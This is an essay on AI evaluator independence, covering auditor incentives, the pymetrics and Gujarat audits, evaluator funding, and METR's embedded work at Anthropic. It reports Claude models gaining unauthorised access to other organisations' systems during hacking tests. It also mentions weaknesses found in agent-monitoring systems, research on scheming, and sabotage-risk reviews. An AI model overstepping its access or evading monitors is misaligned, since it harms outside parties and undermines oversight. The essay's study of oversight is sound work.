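Something similar can happen even if the auditor has not worked for the developer, because the developer can train on prompts the auditor has published. The auditor should still write new tests and, ideally, have someone else check its grading.

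Under the certification contract, the firm is already judging its own work in the current audit. To be candid about the 300 successful attacks, it would have to tell customers that its own design had failed. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that when a firm helped to design the controls under review, "its objectivity deserves scrutiny". Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, and so has an interest in stricter rules about who may provide them. But the point is right, and it matters in practice. In September 2026 the White House published an accord that calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and Desai notes that it does not define independence. A developer could apparently meet that commitment with the certification contract.

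### The pymetrics audit

Real contracts often combine running a system with doing some work for its owner, as a 2020 contract involving pymetrics did. Employers used pymetrics to screen job applicants with online games. For each job, the company trained a model to find applicants who played like the employer's best current staff, then tested the model for bias. It applied the US "four-fifths rule", under which the group with the lowest pass rate should pass at least 80% as often as the group with the highest. If half of the white applicants pass, at least 40% of the Black applicants should pass.

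*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how a team from Northeastern University in Boston checked whether pymetrics' software applied this rule. They call the work a "cooperative audit". Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the auditors state that the company did not alter their methods or results.

The company had a large part in deciding what the audit would test. The audit contract, Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, defined fairness as two conditions: every model ready for use had to meet the four-fifths rule, and the company must not deploy a model that could not meet it. The auditors turned this into five questions, such as whether the code calculated the ratio correctly and whether a careless or malicious person could bypass the check. Before starting, they agreed not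 to challenge the choice of rule, how it was measured or the list of protected groups. They also agreed not to examine combined groups such as Asian women.

Either side could end the contract on 90 days' notice. The project was due to run from 26 March to 31 July 2020, so pymetrics could have used this clause to end it early only by giving notice in roughly the first five weeks. In practice, it could have stopped the work sooner, because the auditors did all their analysis on a virtual machine that the company had set up and paid for.

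The auditors controlled the results, except for proprietary information. But the contract with Northeastern University gave the company 30 days' notice before publication, during which it could start fixing problems and have the fixes recorded in the report.

The work had purposes besides the opinion. The contract also required the auditors to suggest "potential improvements" to the company's system, which amounts to a small consulting service. The company planned to give the report to its clients, and it could announce the project in a press release under the university's name. The contract also stated that neither side was the other's agent, which limits who can make legal commitments for whom but doesn't settle whose aims the work advanced.

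Wilson and colleagues defend the arrangement. They accepted the four-fifths rule because US regulators had proposed it, and they argue that auditors can test a company's standards only after the company has stated them clearly. The lead auditor alone decided how to do the work. The team did not tell the company which tests it would run, except to warn that it might use synthetic data. But the contract had already described one test, in which the team would train the system on data from an artificially uniform group, such as white men only. By cooperating with the company, the auditors also got access to its source code, which outsiders rarely see.

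Under the contract, pymetrics paid a research grant of $104,465. Wilson and colleagues considered working for free, but feared setting a precedent that would exploit graduate students and shut out auditors without other funds. According to Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits*, the lead auditor also had to promise not to take a job with any of the company's competitors, which restricts the auditor but also rules out one conflict of interest.

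The auditors tried to get a biased model past the checks by corrupting the training data, but failed. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, within the limits they set out. This looks like a genuine audit of a narrow claim, combined with a little work for the company. The method and findings were the auditors' own, but the company had helped decide what "fair" would mean.

Six years later, Bommasani and colleagues published an analysis of records from about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had scored between December 2018 and December 2022. They obtained the records under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit, restrict or veto the research. In the pooled data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. That ratio of about 90% looked acceptable, and an earlier analysis by the company's own researchers had also found no violation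 in pooled figures.

Bommasani and colleagues then applied the rule to each job separately, as they argue US guidelines intend. They found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they argued the company had asked the wrong question but did not dispute its arithmetic. The company's owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

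This does not refute the 2020 audit, because Wilson and colleagues examined how the company tested models before use, against a reference group of past players, and expressly left out its later checks on real applicants. But a reader who took "passed" to mean that the models treated Black applicants acceptably in every job would have been wrong. The company cooperated with both teams and could not edit either team's findings. One important difference is that Bommasani and colleagues chose their own question, though they also had far more data.

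A regulator, like a company, can frame a question badly. In July 2025 the auditing firm BABL AI found that a Harver hiring platform complied with New York City's law on hiring algorithms (*Summary of Bias Audit Results*, 2025). The city's guidance for that law describes audits that use a vendor's data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues object that the guidance does not distinguish pooled results from results for each job. An auditor who follows such guidance may miss the same kind of bias while following the regulator rather than the company.

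### Sharing findings so that the developer can repair the model

Strictly separating audit from service seems to make the public less safe. If a tester discovers that a chatbot gives working instructions for an attack, the developer needs to know, and people remain exposed each day the tester stays silent. An independence rule that forbade the tester to help would put the public at risk to protect the tester's reputation.

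None of the four tests requires the auditor to keep its findings from the developer, however. An auditor can give the developer every successful prompt, on the same day if the danger is serious. Wilson and colleagues modelled their 30-day repair period on standard practice in cybersecurity, where researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw before they tell the public. Readers of the report lose nothing as long as it records what the auditor found both before and after the repair. If it recorded only the later results, the developer could fix the 300 prompts that worked and have the auditor report that none did, and readers would not learn of the original failures.

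The auditor also shouldn't keep back successful attacks for the next audit, because users would remain exposed to them in the meantime. It can hand over everything to the developer and write new prompts next time. This takes more work, but it better tests whether the developer has repaired the underlying weakness or only blocked the examples it received.

The objection is stronger when the developer needs advice as well as findings. The person who broke a safeguard may understand better than anyone how to rebuild it, and few people have the skill. Barring every auditor from giving such advice would probably make some models less safe. A better rule would let the tester help with the repair if somebody else then judges whether it works. The SEC's exception for services whose results will not come up in the audit suggests how far this restriction needs to go. A firm that rebuilt a model's defences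 against cyberattacks should not certify those defences, but it could examine how the same developer handles personal data without reviewing its own work. It would still have to deal with having been paid by the developer.

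## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer that hires its own auditor can encourage a mild report without asking for one. The developer chooses the firm, pays it, reads its report, and decides a year later whether to hire it again. The auditor knows this during the audit, so it has a financial reason to soften its findings.

### The renewal calculation

Suppose an auditor has found something serious and could play it down. Softening the report pays, in money terms, when:

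(chance of renewal after a mild report − chance of renewal after a harsh one) × value of future fees > chance of detection × loss if detected

Suppose an auditor has a 90% chance of having its contract renewed after a mild report and a 50% chance after a harsh one. Future fees are worth $2 million, and being caught softening a report would cost the auditor $5 million in lawsuits and lost clients. Softening the report then raises expected fees by $800,000 (0.4 × $2 million). A 16% chance of detection would cancel that gain (0.16 × $5 million), so an honest report is more profitable only if the chance of detection exceeds 16%.

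The threshold rises with the value of the client. If future fees were worth $10 million and nothing else changed, the chance of detection would have to exceed 80%. Above $12.5 million, even certain detection would not be enough. This is a particular worry in AI because a few developers account for most of the work an evaluator might want.

Bias toward the client is also hard to detect. An evaluator can soften a report without writing anything false, by stopping after 50 attack attempts instead of 500 or by describing a working attack as one that takes rare skill. An outsider without access to the model could hardly prove that either choice was made to favour the client.

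The renewal rates above would favor lenient auditors even if no auditor ever thought about fees. If half of auditors were lenient by temperament and half were strict, 73% of the lenient ones would still have their original clients after three rounds of renewal, compared with 12.5% of the strict ones. Lenient auditors would then outnumber strict ones by nearly six to one among long-standing auditors.

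Suppose an outside body draws the auditor by lot each year. The auditor then has the same chance of further work whether its report is mild or harsh. Softening the report gains it nothing, however large the fees are, and loses it money if there is any chance of detection. But a lottery does not prevent bribery. With a 16% chance of detection, a secret payment of more than $800,000 would still be worth taking, and a job offer or a contract for other work might serve as well as cash.

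### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on such a reform comes from polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment run with the state's environmental regulator. Since 1996, the most polluting factories had needed a yearly audit from a private firm or a technical college. The factories in the experiment used private firms and chose and paid these auditors themselves. The auditors visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent their readings to the regulator.

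Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. Despite these rules, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000.

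The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of them, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
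- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

At the plants that kept the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some firms worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second). The improvement also held when researchers compared the same firms under the two sets of incentives, so it did not come merely from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

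Average pollution at the treated plants was also 0.21 standard deviations lower (a measure of how much readings vary) about six months after the last audit visits. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because they introduced all but the accuracy bonus together. They have some non-experimental evidence that the bonus, which they added later, helped in its own right. They also argue that each part needs the others. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a side payment from the plant. Without random assignment, auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency, and without an adequate fee, an assigned auditor might skip the measurements. The experiment therefore does not prove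 that a lottery alone, or a central fund alone, makes auditors honest.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Gujarat already had qualification rules, penalties for cheating and compulsory rotation of auditors, but more than a quarter of audits still contained false reports of compliance. Rotation probably did little because an auditor who has to leave one plant can use a reputation for leniency to win work at the next. An AI audit scheme that rotated auditors but still had developers pay them would have the same weakness.

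The same firms reported more truthfully once the experiment changed the arrangement, which also gives some reason for optimism about the unconscious bias that Bazerman and his colleagues describe. But many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have been committing plain fraud, which people can decide to stop. AI evaluators are more likely to favour the client in a difficult judgement without noticing, and backchecks and bonuses may do less to prevent that. Random assignment should help in both cases, since it removes the reason to please the client.

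Backchecks might be easier in AI in one respect, because a second laboratory can send the same prompts to the same model within hours, without travelling to a factory. It could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests and compare the scores. This would catch invented results and careless grading, but not an evaluator who chose not to test for a particular danger. The Gujarat audits had a fixed list of pollutants with a numerical limit for each, whereas AI audits have no equally settled list of dangers and limits.

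The Gujarat scheme was also enforceable, because a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure. Most AI developers let evaluators in voluntarily and could refuse one they had not chosen. The experiment also had 42 audit firms in its first year. A lottery among three or four qualified AI evaluators would give less protection, because a developer could win favor with all of them. The plants reduced their pollution because the regulator used the reports to punish them, so honest audits of AI models might change very little if nobody acted on them. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

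### Where AI evaluators get their money

Developers do and pay for most testing of advanced models themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps the 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the documents they publish about the testing of their models. The developers' own staff carried out 68% of these evaluations. The same few outside organisations appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. A small group of charities, companies and governments recurred as funders more often than chance would explain. The mapping includes only what evaluators and funders disclose.

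METR, one of the best-known of these outsiders, depends mainly on donations. In August 2026, it announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

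That last rule was once looser, judging by an earlier appeal from METR's founder, Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. METR apparently allowed gifts from people at the AI companies then, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The present ban is clearer and easier for an outsider to check.

METR does accept free tokens from the companies, which measure and price use of their models in these small units of text. It describes the amount as significant and uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering.

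Donations remove the developer's power to withhold a fee, but they can leave an evaluator dependent on one donor. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds tests of its abilities, received about $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our Funding*. The same donor gave it $8.5 million in April 2025. Epoch AI publishes each donation of $70,000 or more, so readers can at least see this dependence.

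Other testers sell products. Apollo Research, which promotes its own product, Watcher, specialises in research on scheming, where an AI model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Apollo was one of four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November 2026, along with METR and the company Goodfire.

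Commercial income can make a tester more independent. A firm with 200 customers of similar size would lose little revenue by upsetting any one of them, so it has less reason to worry about whether a given customer will renew. But a firm that both tests models and sells safety tools has conflicting interests. Alarming findings could help it sell the tools, but it also has a reason to avoid upsetting developers that buy them. Readers of such a firm's reports need to know who its customers are and how much each one pays.

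Underfunding is also a danger, because an evaluator with no money would have no ties to the industry but would be of very little use. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that placing evaluators inside developers may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources.

### The agreement between Anthropic and Accenture

The largest sum promised for outside AI evaluation so far comes from a developer and one of its business partners. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic to attack its models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the goals their makers intend). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion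 over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it said in the same announcement that the money ought to come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic's reason was that neither source exists yet. This is candid and partly a fair excuse, since one company cannot set up a government fund, but the auditor could still lose income after a harsh report.

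The two companies also had a large commercial relationship before the agreement. Anthropic (2025) had announced a partnership the previous December with these main parts:

- a new Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with its own staff and sales effort built around Anthropic's Claude models;
- training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture employees;
- the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by tens of thousands of Accenture developers, which Anthropic's chief executive called "our largest ever deployment";
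- joint products for industries such as banking and health care, and joint investment in a centre to design more of them.

Accenture therefore earns money by persuading other companies to use the models it will now evaluate. If it reported that Claude was unsafe, it could lose sales to banks and hospitals as well as its evaluation work. The renewal calculation should therefore include future fees from all the joint business a harsh report might damage, which could be worth far more than the evaluation contract.

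Accenture's shares rose 7% in after-hours trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). Accenture had promised that day to spend at least $1 billion, so the rise suggests that investors saw a commercial opportunity in the deal, though share prices can move for other reasons.

In Accenture's defence, it is a very large firm with many other clients, so it could survive the loss of Anthropic's business more easily than a small laboratory could. It also doesn't depend on Claude alone, since it announced a similar partnership with OpenAI within days of the December deal, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The second partnership reduces Accenture's reason to flatter Anthropic, but it gives Accenture a stake in how Anthropic compares with its main rival.

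On the day of the Anthropic announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The signatories say that evaluators working inside a frontier developer should not have other significant commercial business with it. On the published facts, Accenture does not meet that condition.

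The signatories also reject any payment or other reward that depends on what the evaluator finds, such as a bonus for a clean report. This rule is much harder to enforce when the reward is a renewed contract, because a developer can drop an evaluator after a harsh report and give cost or scheduling as the reason.

### Free tokens and donors with AI shares

Critics apply the same reasoning to evaluators that take no cash from developers. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed METR as an example of an outside evaluator that could work inside AI companies, and compared this to regulators placing supervisors in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, partly because of METR's finances.

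Gyges argues first that free tokens are a form of payment. Tokens are the main thing AI companies sell, and METR could resell its supply for many millions of dollars, though Gyges is confident it never would. In Gyges's view, an organisation that refuses cash but accepts something worth millions may be behaving ethically without being independent.

The strength of this argument depends on how the evaluator uses the tokens. When METR uses free tokens to test Anthropic's model, it benefits no more than an accountant does from free entry to a client's warehouse. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering. It would otherwise have to buy these tokens, and a developer could presumably withdraw them. If an evaluator values this subsidy at $2 million, and a harsh report would cut its chance of keeping the subsidy from 90% to 50%, the renewal calculation gives the same answer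 as it does for fees.

A fairly simple remedy is for evaluators to pay the standard price for everything except the tests themselves. They would then be ordinary customers, which the SEC's rules allow even accountants to be. Publishing the value of the free usage they receive from each company would also help, because "significant" could mean 1% of a budget or half of it.

Gyges's other financial argument is about donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main source of charitable money for work on AI, and its primary funders are investors in Anthropic. It funded the research centre that METR later separated from. Gyges writes that METR seems to have mostly cut that tie, but that its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money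 to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the same pattern across the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations behind the open letter. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that pay for the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if a charity with ties to BP and Shell funded a group that judged the two companies' environmental record.

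In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and cannot prevent developers from using future access to pressure evaluators. Requiring large donors to declare their holdings would easily close the first gap. No standard that evaluators write for themselves can close the second, because developers control the access.

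A donor's shares are a weaker influence on an evaluator than a client's fee. For the shares to matter, the donor would have to care more about their value than about the purpose of the gift, and the evaluator would have to know or guess this and depend on that donor. METR has many donors, and the $10 million from RAND equals about a seventh of the commitments METR announced in August. People who give to AI safety groups may also want to hear bad news, so a reader might worry more that they prefer alarming results.

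Bak-Coleman also anticipates the reply that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. This would remove the motive of personal gain, but a charity that holds Anthropic shares still has more to give away when the company does well. Bak-Coleman argues that the structure matters more than anybody's intentions, because the public has to be able to trust the evaluators. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy supports the critics on this point, since its test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

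METR's record counts in its favour. In 2026, it published summaries of weaknesses its staff had found in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. An evaluator worried about losing its tokens would have had a reason to keep quiet. METR might still have been harsher without the tokens, but no evaluator could rule that out about itself.

METR could also reply that it never claimed to meet the standard its critics are applying. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an older statement, METR "has not intended to claim to have audited anything". That answers a charge of false advertising, but it doesn't help readers decide how far to trust a METR report, especially once a developer has likened METR's role to that of a bank supervisor. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. The review would cost little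 compared with $71 million, and would give readers a list of facts about conflicts that bloggers now argue over.

### Other ways to choose and pay

Most reform proposals try to stop an auditor's pay from depending on what it reports. The table compares them with current practice.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What a harsh report could cost the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hiring | The developer | The developer | Renewal, and any other business with the developer |
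| Donations | The evaluator offers and the developer grants access | Donors | Access, free tokens, and the goodwill of donors with AI shares |
| A fund that developers run | Developers jointly | Developers jointly | Work at every member company |
| A compulsory levy with assignment by lot | An independent body | Developers, at a fixed rate | Little, unless the developer can offer other favours |
| Appointment by a regulator | The government | Taxpayers or the developer | The regulator's goodwill |
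| Payment by users | Insurers, customers or investors | The same users | Access, if the developer grants it voluntarily |

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a version of the pooled approach in which frontier developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, because charitable money is unpredictable and too small to support the field. The developers' Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

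Pooling makes auditors less independent if the developers also control who gets the work. Suppose five developers would each have offered an auditor $2 million in future fees. If a joint committee of the five decides on renewal, a harsh report on one of them puts all $10 million at risk, and the chance of detection needed to keep the auditor honest rises from 16% to 80%. Even if they are rivals, all five have some interest in lenient audits. A fund therefore needs a board that the developers do not appoint and a way of assigning auditors, such as a lottery, that ignores their past verdicts.

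A compulsory levy is better than voluntary contributions in that a developer cannot stop paying after a bad report. But it requires a law, and somebody has to set the rate. The Gujarat experiment offers little guidance on levies because Duflo and colleagues raised the money for the central pool themselves. The plants did not have to pay for their auditors, and nobody tested whether the industry would have accepted a levy.

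The Gujarat experiment suggests that better pay could ease the shortage of qualified evaluators. Certified auditors offered to do more audits than there were plants in the scheme, probably because the scheme paid better than the open market. A well-financed AI fund might attract new firms in the same way, though training people to attack an advanced model takes longer than hiring out an existing team.

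If a regulator appointed the auditor, the developer could not legally refuse the choice or delay access until a friendlier firm was free. But the regulator might have its own reasons to want a particular answer, as the American and British governments do when they test AI models while promoting their AI industries. Having the regulator pick the auditor by lottery would reduce that risk, and publishing the draw would let outsiders check it.

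User-paid audits have a precedent in credit ratings, which are opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay. Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings, but some agencies charge investors instead. In a study that Duflo and colleagues cite, Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that a borrower-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the renewal calculation would predict. The comparison was not an experiment, so other differences between the agencies might explain part of the gap.

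Users of AI models would find it harder to pay for audits than investors do. An investor-paid agency can do much of its work from published accounts, while an AI auditor needs the developer's cooperation. A large bank or a group of insurers could demand an audit before signing a contract, but an ordinary customer could not. Each user would also prefer to let someone else pay and then read the published report. Restricting reports to subscribers would solve that problem, but then other people whom the model might harm could not read them.

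A developer can change its own contracts before any of these systems exist. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required borrowers to pay for ratings up front, so borrowers could no longer withhold the fee if they disliked the rating. A developer could go further by paying five years of evaluation fees in advance to a foundation outside its control and letting the foundation choose the evaluators. It could also agree not to renew any evaluator's contract at the end of the term, and to do no other business with the evaluators during the term or for some years afterwards. Anthropic and Accenture would have to give up much of their existing partnership to meet that last condition.

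## Working inside the company and publishing what is found

An evaluator with secure funding still needs the developer's permission to see anything a customer cannot. The more it wants to see, the more it depends on the developer's staff, who open the files, answer the questions and decide what has to stay secret. An outside evaluator can publish whatever it likes about a public model, but it has to guess how the company trains, monitors and uses the model.

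### What an evaluator gains and gives up inside

Preparing for outside review can uncover problems before the reviewers have read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its staff had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the outside reviewer, they found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

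An insider can also test systems that have no public version. Earlier in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. No customer uses that system, so someone outside the company would have had nothing to attack.

In return, the evaluator has to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions reduce leaks, but they probably make errors harder to catch, because colleagues who may not know which model is being tested can't easily question the conclusions. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for hackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had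 stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its computer systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In September 2026, Amodei called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun with a team from METR. It explained that it wanted to account publicly for its decisions but could not publish all the information behind them, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would see the information and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

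Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian-language report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, set out the main terms:

- Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, with roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have.
- Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.
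- METR publishes its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them.
- Anthropic can require redactions (the removal of particular passages or facts) in narrow categories that it defined in advance. Examples are customer data, confidential communications with lawyers and details of how its models are built.
- METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal what they hide.

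These terms are good on conclusions and fairly good on disclosure. METR's right to criticise a redaction is important because readers who know that METR objected to one can discount the reassuring parts of the report. The terms on scope are weaker. Anthropic's employees are encouraged to talk but not required to, and a busy or nervous employee can put off a meeting for a long time without formally refusing.

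Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily, and no law requires it to keep letting METR work inside the company. It had also signed the White House accord on outside evaluators, but that is a voluntary pledge as well. An evaluator in this position has to consider how its next report will affect its access, much as a paid auditor has to consider whether the client will renew its contract.

Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first condition more clearly than the second, since it uses Anthropic's equipment and accepts free tokens. Accenture, also listed as an evaluator, has a large business in Claude that could affect its independence. The other evaluator already at work is SecureBio, and Anthropic was in early talks with several more, including the model-sharing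 platform Hugging Face.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Tests inside a company are especially hard to repeat because, unlike with a public model, another laboratory cannot rerun METR's interview with an Anthropic engineer or examine an internal tool that only six outsiders may open.

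### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest institutions. Examiners at a large American bank work on site for most of the year and see its internal records. METR's team also works inside the company, but its powers are very different from those of bank examiners.

| | Examiners at a large US bank | METR's team at Anthropic |
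|---|---|---|
| Reason the company admits them | The law requires it | The company volunteered |
| Access to records | The bank must hand them over | Employees have encouragement to share |
| Power to force changes | The regulator can issue orders and fines and remove executives | None |
| Publication | The law keeps most findings confidential | METR publishes, subject to redactions |
| Size of team | Dozens at the largest banks | Six |

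METR has an advantage over bank examiners in publication. Examiners don't need publicity because their agencies can privately order a bank to fix a problem. METR has to rely on publicity, so control over its reports matters more than it would for a regulator.

Even examiners with legal powers can grow too close to the banks they supervise, a problem known as regulatory capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. Beim's 2009 report described supervisors who deferred to the banks and an internal culture that discouraged staff from speaking up. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011, secretly recorded meetings in which colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012, and she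 later released the recordings. Segarra said she was dismissed for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

Examiners can also miss problems that the company does not tell them about. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office, although one federal regulator had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate subcommittee concluded the next year that the bank had withheld information about the trades and that the regulator had failed to pursue warning signs.

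These cases suggest that working inside a bank does not ensure tough oversight, even when the government pays the examiners and they have the power to demand records. The cases do not show how often capture happens, and examiners at other banks may have been tough. Bank regulators respond partly by moving lead examiners between banks after a few years. METR could rotate its team too, but it would soon run short of people. It could more easily have each report reviewed by a colleague who has never worked at Anthropic, and bar embedded staff from taking a job there for a year or two afterwards.

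### Friends, numbers and the power to end it

A month before Anthropic published the terms, Gyges rejected the comparison with bank regulators. Gyges wrote that bank regulators work for the government and can help send bankers to prison, while METR's staff would earn nonprofit salaries and mostly spend time with their friends or their bosses' friends.

Gyges puts the most weight on social ties, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosted some employees of AI developers. Several prominent METR employees used to hold senior roles at Coefficient Giving. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR thanked him in some of its early work. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would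 probably have to withdraw from an audit.

METR deserves credit for disclosing its ties, but its general statement doesn't show which of the six researchers have close friends at Anthropic. Moore and his colleagues tested only brief acquaintance, so their experiments offer little reassurance about friendships of several years, which may matter far more. METR could choose a team without close friends at the company and say so. The ties between METR's leaders and Anthropic's would remain, and these matter because METR's leaders control the team members' careers.

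Gyges also argues that METR is far too small. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, and Gyges doubts that more than a small fraction of them work directly on evaluating models. Anthropic has thousands of employees. It scanned 481 million transcripts, which six people would need nearly 670 years to read if each read one a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

One person found real weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks, so a small team can do good work on a few well-chosen questions. But no auditor reads everything, and a small team cannot show that nothing else is wrong. If METR does not mention a subject, its readers should not assume that the subject is free of problems.

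Gyges lists revocability last, as the least of the problems, but it may be the most serious. METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice", as Gyges puts it. More staff and fewer friendships would not help an evaluator that was removed after its first harsh report. Anthropic could instead have signed an agreement giving an established auditor enforceable powers of oversight.

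METR has some protection because expelling it would embarrass a company that has publicly promoted the arrangement. A developer that wanted less scrutiny would probably do better to answer more slowly, cancel meetings and leave new projects out of the shared folders. A fixed term of several years would make expulsion harder, and a public count of unanswered requests would expose stalling. Gyges also accuses Amodei of making the banking comparison in bad faith, but the argument does not depend on that charge.

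### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's internal evidence for a year before the new arrangement. Anthropic writes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, and it has asked METR to assess the arguments. The reviews show how much METR could learn from non-public evidence and how much of that evidence readers had to take on trust.

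The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might, on its own initiative, do something that later contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team and sample data from its alignment tests. METR interviewed key employees and asked the company to complete a checklist of the assumptions behind the argument. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

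Anthropic had also asked METR to comment on the passages it planned to remove from the public version, using four criteria:

- **Scope**: what kinds of information the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification**: whether METR agreed with the company's stated reasons.
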